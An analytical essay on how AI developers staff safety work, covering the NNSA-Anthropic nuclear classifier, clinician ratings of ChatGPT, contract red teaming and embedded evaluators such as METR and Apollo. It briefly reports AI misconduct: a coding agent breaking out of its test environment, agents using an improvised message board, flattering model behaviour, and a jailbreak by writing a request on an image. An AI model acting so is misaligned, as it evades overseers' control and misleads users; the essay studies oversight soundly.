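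NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that separate weapons development from talk about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, the company explained in August 2025. The agency couldn't reveal all it knew and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic used the agency's example prompts to generate artificial ones. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

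The government's experts described the threat and judged the results, both partners wrote tests, and Anthropic built the remedy. Anthropic says the hardest part was overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private company.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. For those figures to hold, nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been weapons prompts, so if there were roughly 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent could still produce no false alarms in 80 tries. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear matters is innocent, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real catches.

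When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it caught the company's own red teamers, who hadn't known it was running. It also raised some false alarms. News from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. Somebody who studies how the public talks about the news might have predicted these false alarms, but a nuclear physicist probably couldn't have.

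Anthropic wrote that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between the risk of blocking coursework and the risk of helping a weapons programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could confirm that the labels were correct, but Anthropic decided how to weigh the two risks.

### What each field contributes

Only *machine-learning* staff can change what a model learns. Other specialists can say what is wrong with a reply, but machine-learning staff have to find the cause in the data or the scoring and remove it. *Security* engineers think about what an attacker would actually do, which is often very simple. Microsoft's red team got an image-reading model to give illegal advice by writing the request on a picture. It also found an outdated component, FFmpeg, in a video tool that could have let an attacker into the internal network. That fault had nothing to do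 with AI, so a team of AI specialists who examined only the model would have missed it.

*Biologists and chemists* know which steps in making a weapon are hard, so they can tell whether a model's answer removes a real obstacle or repeats a textbook. Developers want them to do safety work as well as give advice. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, a 2026 job posting, describes a role designing model evaluations and writing threat models. Anthropic wants a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five to eight years in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and some knowledge of "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

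*Nuclear and radiological* experts have knowledge that a company can't get just by hiring them, because much of it is secret and the company may not be allowed to hold it. Publishing on the subject is also risky, since a paper could help someone build a weapon. For that reason, the *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, run by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, releases material only after domain experts have reviewed it.

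Anthropic divides this kind of expertise into narrow roles. On two consecutive days in August 2026, it advertised for a *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) and a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026). Splitting the work by type of weapon gives each subject someone who knows it well, but it can also leave gaps between subjects, as critics feared when OpenAI put separate leaders in charge of biology and cybersecurity.

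*Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists* can tell distress from illness, and know that a kind reply can do harm. In its tests, Microsoft's red team poses as users who have lost a relative, want mental health advice or intend to hurt themselves. It is writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Relevant experience can also come from outside a clinic. OpenAI asks applicants for its *Strategic Risk Analyst, Behavioral & Psychological Risk* role to have at least five years in forensic, clinical or trust-and-safety work, and experience assessing the risk of violence, self-harm or addiction.

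*Child-protection* specialists know how abuse begins, and it seldom begins with anything explicit. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model works well for judging whether a reply contains sexual content, but an adult who gradually persuades a child to keep secrets may never write a sexual word. A child-protection specialist can tell the team which other signs to look for.

*Lawyers* establish what the team may legally do, including whether it may test a model for abuse images. They also establish when staff may read a user's conversation, how long staff may keep it and when staff must call the police. Lawyers sometimes advise colleagues to write less down, so a lawyer shouldn't decide what goes into the hazard log.

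*Social scientists* study how people react to a system and to being tested. Tara Behrend, an organisational psychologist at Michigan State University, told the National Academies' workshop about an AI system for training surgeons. The students feared that it would record their mistakes, so they performed unnaturally and the training worked less well. Volunteers who know that a company is reading their chats with an assistant may be just as guarded. Social scientists can also help with language and culture. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well. But a translated test won't reveal when a reply that is tactful in one country can be an insult in another.

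*Safety engineers* study how the parts of a system interact, and *human factors* specialists study the people in it. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The remaining staff handled only difficult calls, with no breaks between them, and became more stressed and anxious. The same could happen to someone who reviews flagged conversations at night if a program handles all the mild cases. Microsoft says its red teamers need to be able to step away from disturbing material and need mental health support. Banks also warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report accidents.

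### How 170 clinicians judged a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners had worked on how ChatGPT responds to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. This is one of the largest uses of outside experts by an AI developer.

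The clinicians did several of the five tasks. They advised on OpenAI's definitions of the problems, wrote ideal replies, analysed the models' answers and rated their safety. OpenAI's staff did the training. The company needed the clinicians' knowledge in written form because there were far more cases than any group of doctors could read about. It estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that is about half a million people a week.

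Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that the new version gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies on severe mental illness, 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer on attachment. OpenAI claimed a larger fall in its headline, of 65 to 80 percent, but that is its own estimate for real conversations, measured against its own written guides and compared with the version of GPT-5 from that August. The clinicians' figures are better evidence, although OpenAI doesn't explain in the post whether they knew which model had written each reply. Neither set of figures shows that any user's health improved.

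When the clinicians labelled the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

How far 71 percent agreement is above chance depends on the share of replies the clinicians disliked. Two people labelling replies at random would agree 50 percent of the time if each labelled half of them desirable, and 68 percent of the time if each labelled four in five desirable. OpenAI's post doesn't give the clinicians' share, but the company had picked hard conversations, so bad replies were presumably common, which would put the agreement well above chance.

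If every reply has a correct label, and clinicians identify it independently and with equal accuracy, then two clinicians who agree 74 percent of the time must each be right about 85 percent of the time. That is respectable for a difficult judgement, but too low to test a strict standard. If the standard allows the assistant to fail in at most five of 1,000 simulated conversations, a single clinician who is wrong 15 percent of the time would wrongly mark about 150 of a perfect assistant's conversations as failures.

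Adding clinicians improves accuracy, but a majority vote of three would still be right only about 94 percent of the time, which is far too rough for a limit of five in 1,000. Requiring all three to call a reply bad would reduce false failures to three or four in 1,000, but the panel would then miss nearly four in ten of the replies that really were bad.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Random mistakes push both models' measured failure rates towards the middle, which makes an improvement look smaller than it is. The fall of 39 to 52 percent could be an underestimate if the clinicians' mistakes were random.

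The clinicians may have disagreed about what a good reply should do rather than made mistakes. In one reply that OpenAI published as an example of the new behaviour, the model tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. One psychiatrist might want the chatbot to say this clearly, while another might worry that contradicting the belief will drive the user away before he has talked to anyone else. If clinicians disagree for reasons like these, a vote only shows which view had more supporters, however large the panel is.

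A company that uses expert judgment as its standard for replies should publish how often the experts agreed, and set aside the replies they disagreed on for discussion. It can also ask narrower questions, since clinicians will probably agree more often on whether a reply gave the user new evidence for his belief than on whether the reply was good. If two respectable schools of thought remain, the company has to pick one, and it should say that it did so instead of presenting the result as what clinicians recommend.

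OpenAI also tested whether the model could keep "safety summaries" of risk signs that build up slowly over a conversation. It found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies noticeably worse. But most of those users were presumably well, so their preferences can't show whether the summaries help someone who is ill.

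### How much of the work is machine learning?

People in the field disagree about how many such experts a safety team needs. The case for filling the team with machine-learning researchers starts from the order of precedence. A tendency to flatter or deceive comes from training, so only people who can change the training can remove it. OpenAI wants researchers on its pretraining safety team who can spot worrying behaviour as it first emerges in a model and design training that makes "safer behavior the default", which is work a clinician can't do. Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence goes further and describes safety as a technical problem that engineering and scientific breakthroughs will solve.

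Bullwinkel and colleagues quote Sutskever's letter and reply that solving safety by technical advances alone is unrealistic. They compare it with computer security, where nobody expects a perfect system and defenders try to make an attack cost more than it would gain, partly through laws and repeated rounds of breaking and fixing. The comparison fits attackers well, but it fits the man with the radio less well because he isn't attacking anything, so raising the cost of an attack won't deter him.

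In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave a different reason for a wider mix of fields. Developers teach a model what people want by asking people questions. But people have biases, know little about most subjects and give different answers depending on how a question is worded, so a model would learn their mistakes even if the machine learning worked perfectly. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a fair example.

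Their main example was *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person picks the winner. If the judge can follow an argument and give up a bias when it's pointed out, the honest side should win, and she will reach better answers than she could alone. If she prefers arguments that flatter her, the method trains the systems to flatter her more skilfully. Irving and Askell suspected that judges above some threshold of ability would do well, though they called this only an intuition. They wanted to test this in experiments where people played the AI systems, because the models of 2019 couldn't hold such a debate in ordinary language.

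Today's models can, so that reason for leaving machine learning out of the experiments no longer applies. Learning how well people judge still requires studying people. But the title is broader than the argument supports, because experiments like these need somebody who has run large studies on human subjects, can program and can talk to machine-learning researchers. Few economists or anthropologists fit that description. They could still be useful on a product team, which often needs to find out what people are using the product for.

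Safety engineers also object to the more basic assumption that the model is the thing to make safe. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that safety emerges from technical, social and institutional parts acting together, so staff have to design it across all of them. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this argument to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published in January 2025. He writes that the survey concentrates on technical remedies and often equates safety with model reliability. Even a perfectly reliable model can do harm if a hospital uses it for the wrong patients. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can say what such a system is for.

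That conclusion is too strong, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were less dangerous in any setting where nobody put the knowledge back. But whether anyone puts it back depends on people and systems outside the model, which supports Dobbe's wider point.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) offers some evidence on whether AI companies could use the safety engineers' methods. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and showed them Leveson's STPA and an older method, *failure mode and effects analysis*. In the older method, engineers list the ways each function could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This provides the ranking that STPA lacks, though multiplying the scores can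 rank a frequent nuisance above a rare catastrophe.

The interviewees thought both methods could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's pace. These were first impressions, since none of them had to use either method for the study. Only two of the 30 were engineers, though engineers would have to carry out most of the changes. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study of eight practitioners, by Martelaro and colleagues, which concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. A company that hires a safety engineer should expect her to spend her first months adapting her methods.

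The *Science of Safe AI* workshop called for four research communities: machine learning theorists, builders of large models, specialists in mathematical proof, and researchers who study how people interact with AI. This mix is more technical than Dobbe might like. It may suit a research programme, but a product team staffed this way would have nobody with the medical knowledge to judge whether a person is ill.

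Much of the disagreement about the mix of fields comes from counting people without asking which tasks they do. Designing and testing remedies takes the most hours, and most of that work is machine learning, so it's reasonable for engineers to make up the largest group. But an hour of a virologist's time can determine whether a thousand hours of engineering went into the right problem. The proportions matter less than whether a competent person makes each judgement and whether colleagues act on it.

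Specialists on a safety team may not have enough power to act on their judgement. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University told the National Academies' workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had less power than others in their project team, and had to compromise on practices they thought important. A single psychiatrist among nine engineers is in a similar position, especially if she can't read the code. It would help to write down in advance which judgements are hers, so that a colleague who wants to overrule her has to go to their manager.

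### Staffing a team of ten

Suppose a company that trains its own model can afford ten people for the safety of one product, and wants them all on its staff. The table gives a reasonable mix for a general assistant with distressed users, and for two other products. The numbers are a judgement, and another manager might well move one or two people.

| Field | Assistant with distressed users | Coding agent | Biology research tool |
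|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Internal tools and data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Psychiatry and clinical psychology | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Child protection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Social science | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety engineering and human factors | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the assistant's team, the psychiatrist and the clinical psychologist describe how conversations go wrong and judge the replies. The team has both so that it can find out where they disagree. The child-protection specialist does the same work for younger users. Of the three machine-learning engineers, one changes the training, one builds the simulated users, and one builds the model that scans whole conversations for signs of trouble. The social scientist designs the rating studies and checks whether the simulated man behaves like real people. The safety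 engineer runs the hazard analysis and plans the night shift. The security engineer controls who can see the transcripts and tests the tricks users try, such as presenting a suicide plan as fiction.

The tenth person builds the tools the rest of the team needs to work quickly. A clinician who has to wait a week for an engineer to find forty transcripts, for example, will judge very few. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to build such tools for its safety teams, including for work on mental health.

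The team has no lawyer of its own, because its legal questions come in bursts and the company's legal department can answer them. The executive, not the team, decides what risk is acceptable. The team gives him two or three options, with the likely effects of each on people who are ill, people who only seem to be, and everybody else. Before he chooses, he should also hear from people who have had psychosis and from relatives like the man's sister.

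A *coding agent* writes and runs programs, so its hazards are different. It might delete a backup, leave a security hole in a customer's website or, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, break out of its test environment. Judging its output takes a security engineer's skill at working out what a command would do to a particular computer system. Four engineers work on training because much of the remedy lies there. For its role *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI wants people who can turn real failures into training that prevents similar ones.

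The second safety specialist studies the programmer who is supposed to supervise the agent. By the hundredth request for permission, he is probably clicking "yes" without reading. David Bates of Harvard fears that doctors will likewise check AI systems less closely as the systems get more accurate. Cummings described operators who could watch a self-driving car but couldn't step in to prevent a crash. A coding agent that asks for permission only before irreversible steps might get more careful answers.

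The *biology research tool* helps laboratories design experiments. Its three domain experts could be a virologist, a toxicologist and somebody who has worked in biosecurity. They have to recognise both ordinary and dangerous laboratory work, because laboratories will stop using a tool that refuses half of a vaccine researcher's questions. A virologist would also ask for test results on each family of viruses instead of an average. The machine-learning engineers work with these experts to build tests, datasets and filters. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* describes a similar group, in which the manager leads research engineers. The lawyer works with the team every day to decide which institutions may use the tool, what export rules apply and what the company must do when a customer's request looks criminal. The security engineer protects the tool's weights and the tests, since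 a good set of questions about making a pathogen is also worth stealing.

Every team will face some hazards that none of its members is qualified to assess. For example, a programmer who has slept three hours in four days may start talking to the coding agent about his neighbours in a way that suggests a mental health crisis, and none of the ten people responsible for that agent would know what to do. The company should therefore give every team the name of a clinician on the assistant's team they can call, and count those calls as part of her job.

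## Employees, outside experts or AI systems

The clinician who takes calls from the coding agent's team is an employee, but the company could instead pay a psychiatrist by the hour, or have a language model read the exhausted programmer's messages and suggest what to do. The right choice depends on how soon the team needs an answer, how much confidential material the adviser has to see, whether the adviser is free to say something unwelcome, whether anyone will remember the case next year, and how much each option costs.

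A company can also use several kinds of outside experts. *Contract red teamers* spend a few weeks attacking a model. An *advisory council* meets occasionally to comment on plans. An *embedded evaluator* belongs to an outside organisation but assesses the company's models and practices from inside. The table is a rough comparison, and a good contract can change almost any entry.

| Option | Speed | Confidential material | Independence | Continuity | Cost |
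|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Same day | Nearly everything her work needs | Weak if the group she checks sets her pay | Years | A salary, including the quiet weeks |
| Contract red teamer | Weeks to recruit and brief | The model, but seldom its training data | Fair, though the company decides whom to hire again | Ends with the contract | Low for each project |
| Advisory council | The next meeting | Mostly summaries | Good, but without power | Years, at a few days a year | Low |
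| Embedded evaluator | Months to negotiate, then quick | Close to an employee's, at best | Strong if somebody else pays and chooses | Depends on the agreement | High, including the staff time it takes up |
| AI system | Seconds | Whatever the company feeds it | Poor if the company judges its models with its own models | Until the next version replaces it | Low for each judgement, high to check properly |

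### Contract red teaming

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the company runs external red teaming. Staff decide which risks matter most for a new model and recruit people who know about them. They write the testers' instructions and choose which version of the model to give them. Afterwards, staff sort through the findings and turn some into automatic tests that they can rerun on later models.

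OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, a range of people that no company could sensibly keep on its payroll. They worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, and used the full iPhone app in the last phase.

Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that, in rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI trained the model to use a few approved voices and added a program that cuts off the audio if the voice changes. The program is an added safeguard, but the training changed how the model tends to speak, so a discovery during testing can still affect the design.

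Outside testing can influence a model's design only if it comes early enough. OpenAI says that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that the assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates. But even these early versions have usually been through pretraining. Testers can still influence the scoring, tools and safeguards, while their findings about the pretraining data can only be applied to the next model.

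Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. Findings go out of date as the model changes, the work exposes people to distressing material, and a record of successful attacks is useful to attackers. They also expect that as models become more capable, testers will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A tester who reports a problem has often left by the time somebody needs to check the fix, so the check has to be done by an employee, or at least someone with a much longer contract.

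A company can get some expertise only from governments, as with the nuclear classifier. Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers plan. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an American government team that combined specialists in ordinary computer security with specialists in AI agents, and whose findings led to fixes.

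A developer shouldn't rely too heavily on the U.S. Center for AI Safety. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### Advisory councils

In October 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which included researchers on mental health and child development. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

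Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, shows that a council can influence a company's decisions but can also be overruled. In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a limited trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

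The board had the most influence over whether to build a product at all, and while management was still undecided. Once the chief executive had decided, a member's resignation carried more weight than a vote, but each member could resign only once.

A council is much less useful for details. It could tell an AI company that a chatbot's agreement can make a delusion worse, but it wouldn't know that the training group had begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings unless someone thought to include that in the briefing papers.

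### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is an attempt to give outsiders an insider's view. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let embedded evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The White House Accord later included independent assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

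The first such team at Anthropic consists of six people from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The six have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The terms exclude customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

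METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The six also can't share what they learn with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but an evaluator who finds something strange can't ask a colleague outside the group about it, even if that colleague knows the most about the subject.

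Other evaluators get less. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
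- The top tier adds employee-like access. So far only METR has it.

SecureBio's biologists know more about pathogens than most people at METR, but for now Anthropic could stop them from publishing an unwelcome finding. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

METR has already shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the section on AI-driven research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor.

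Redaction has turned out to be the harder problem. Three weeks after the new arrangement became public, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is far broader than the categories it announced in October. After a pilot earlier in the year at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the omissions it noted, redactions had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

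Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers speed up AI research. That's a fair reason, and safety-minded readers might agree with it. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't weigh for themselves. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

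### Who pays, and how far six people can see

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic, but critics still doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

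By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. No non-profit evaluator could easily match that. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or from a pool, much like the common fund from which the researchers in Gujarat paid their auditors.

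On the day the partnership was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wanted evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the companies they assess, and whose payment never depends on their findings. Accenture advises businesses and governments on how to use AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology even if its fee from Anthropic doesn't depend on what it finds.

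Team size matters as well as money. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Employee-level access gives the team as many documents as an employee gets, and he expects it to spend most of its time keeping up with them. Anthropic has about 880 employees for every METR evaluator.

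Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Banks also can't legally choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas an AI company can limit an evaluator's access or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press points out. If I had to choose, I would fix that before enlarging METR's team, because a larger team isn't much of an improvement if the company can still remove it for asking unwelcome questions.

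### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI assigned each of its four assessors a subject. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour. It will also examine whether the behaviour has already occurred inside OpenAI and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises scored tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro.

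Goodfire's job is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is therefore a weaker check on OpenAI than the other three, but it may change more designs than any of them, because its findings go straight to the people who run the training.

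Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers say these terms fall well short of it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

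Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list has seen agents using an improvised message board, as OpenAI's staff did in May, and mentions it to an Apollo researcher in the lunch queue. The researcher has to involve OpenAI before asking her more. If OpenAI won't confirm her story and he can't find the message board in the data he is allowed to see, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

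OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its approach has some advantages. Lunchtime remarks are often wrong, and a team of six with four precise claims to test may learn more than a team that can look at everything. Apollo can also publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. In an earlier pilot, outside evaluators found faults that OpenAI says it has since fixed, though they hadn't verified the fixes when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

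Still, the critics are right about the pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, calls it an "awkward overpromise". An employee's main advantage over a contractor is that she comes across things she didn't know to ask about. OpenAI's terms let assessors answer questions that somebody has already thought of, but a developer mostly needs outsiders for questions that nobody has thought of yet.

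### When the model knows more than the expert

AI systems are the cheapest source of expertise, and on some subjects they now outperform the people a company could hire. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions, with text and images, about practical problems in virus laboratories, and dozens of virologists helped to write them. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to fit their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts. Later models have scored higher, and xAI reported about 61 percent for Grok 4 in the summer of 2025.

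These scores are a strong reason to have a model help judge dangerous answers, but not to rely on it alone. A model that scores 61 percent still gets 39 percent of the questions wrong. The test also measures whether a model can solve laboratory problems, which is different from recognising how much an answer would help someone with bad intentions and poor equipment.

A virologist who scores 22 percent can't check a better-informed judge by comparing its verdicts with her own, because most of their disagreements may be her mistakes. She can instead plant answers that laboratory results have shown to be dangerous. If a company plants 300 such answers and the judge catches them all, the company can be 95 percent confident that the judge misses fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. The calculation fails if the real cases are harder than the planted ones, or if the judge can tell which ones are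 planted.

She can also ask the model for its reasons. People can often confirm a mistake they wouldn't have found, so a virologist may see at once that a protocol fails at the third step when the model points to it. But a fluent explanation can be wrong, so she should try to refute it, not just ask herself whether it sounds right. Using another developer's model as a second judge helps a little. But two models trained on much the same text may miss the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who trained in different laboratories.

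None of these methods works where there is no known answer. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply was, so a model can't outscore them in any clear sense. Its judgments can only match those of some clinicians, and the company should know which ones.

A company also has to run the planted cases again whenever it replaces its AI judge with a newer version, because a model that is better overall may be worse at this one job. Keeping those cases secret and up to date for years is a job for an employee.

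### Meta's automated reviews

A company can automate the decision as well as the reading. In May 2025, citing internal documents, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of new features for risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still handle new or complex ones. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety and of risks to young people.

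That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that a more automated process had replaced much of the manual review. Outsiders can't tell from this whether more or fewer harmful features reached users.

There is a good case for the plan. Human reviewers get tired, apply rules unevenly and hold up hundreds of harmless changes. If they spend less time on button colours, they have more for the features that matter. The weak point is the questionnaire, because deciding which cases are easy takes as much expertise as deciding the hard ones. A product lead who wants her assistant to remember conversations from month to month may answer, in good faith, that the feature collects no new data. The program then classes it as low-risk, and no person considers how it would affect the man with the radio.

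A company could get most of the savings and avoid much of this danger by letting the program escalate any project but clear only the types that people have already studied. Reviewers could then examine a random 5 percent of the cleared projects in full. If they keep finding hazards in the sample, the program is clearing too many projects.

### Which roles need permanent staff

The people who can change the training are the strongest candidates for permanent posts, because they need daily access to confidential material and their fixes take months. Someone also has to stay long enough to maintain the hazard analysis and remember why the company rejected a design two years ago. The people who can stop a run at night have to be employees too, because a contractor is unlikely to have the authority and a monitoring model shouldn't be the only one with it.

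For each serious hazard of its product, a developer also needs at least one domain expert on the staff. She should know the subject well enough to recognise when a question is beyond her and to find the right outsider to answer it. She must also make sure that colleagues act on the answer. Without her, the developer may not realise that it has received bad advice.

Companies can bring in outside experts for rarer knowledge, such as a language that few staff speak. They should also have new outsiders try to attack their systems, even when they have good attackers on staff, and should always have outsiders judge the company's own conduct. AI systems can do most of the first reading and the repeated testing, as long as people check a sample.

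The head of a fast-moving company might reasonably object that this is too many permanent staff. A psychiatrist who no longer sees patients loses some of the expertise the company hired her for, and after three years she may think like her colleagues. Outside experts bring more current experience and perspectives, and they are easier to replace. If models already outperform most virologists in virology, the company could employ a few good generalists, hire specialists by the day and spend the savings on computing. Shorter training cycles strengthen this argument.

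That objection is convincing about knowledge, but much less so about memory and authority. Knowledge is becoming easier to get, so a safety team may well need fewer specialists. But OpenAI's staff had the May warning and still failed to connect it with the July outage. A permanent half-time post would address the point about stale experts. The psychiatrist could spend two or three days a week at the company and the rest in her clinic, and she would still be at the company the following year to follow up on the problem she reported.
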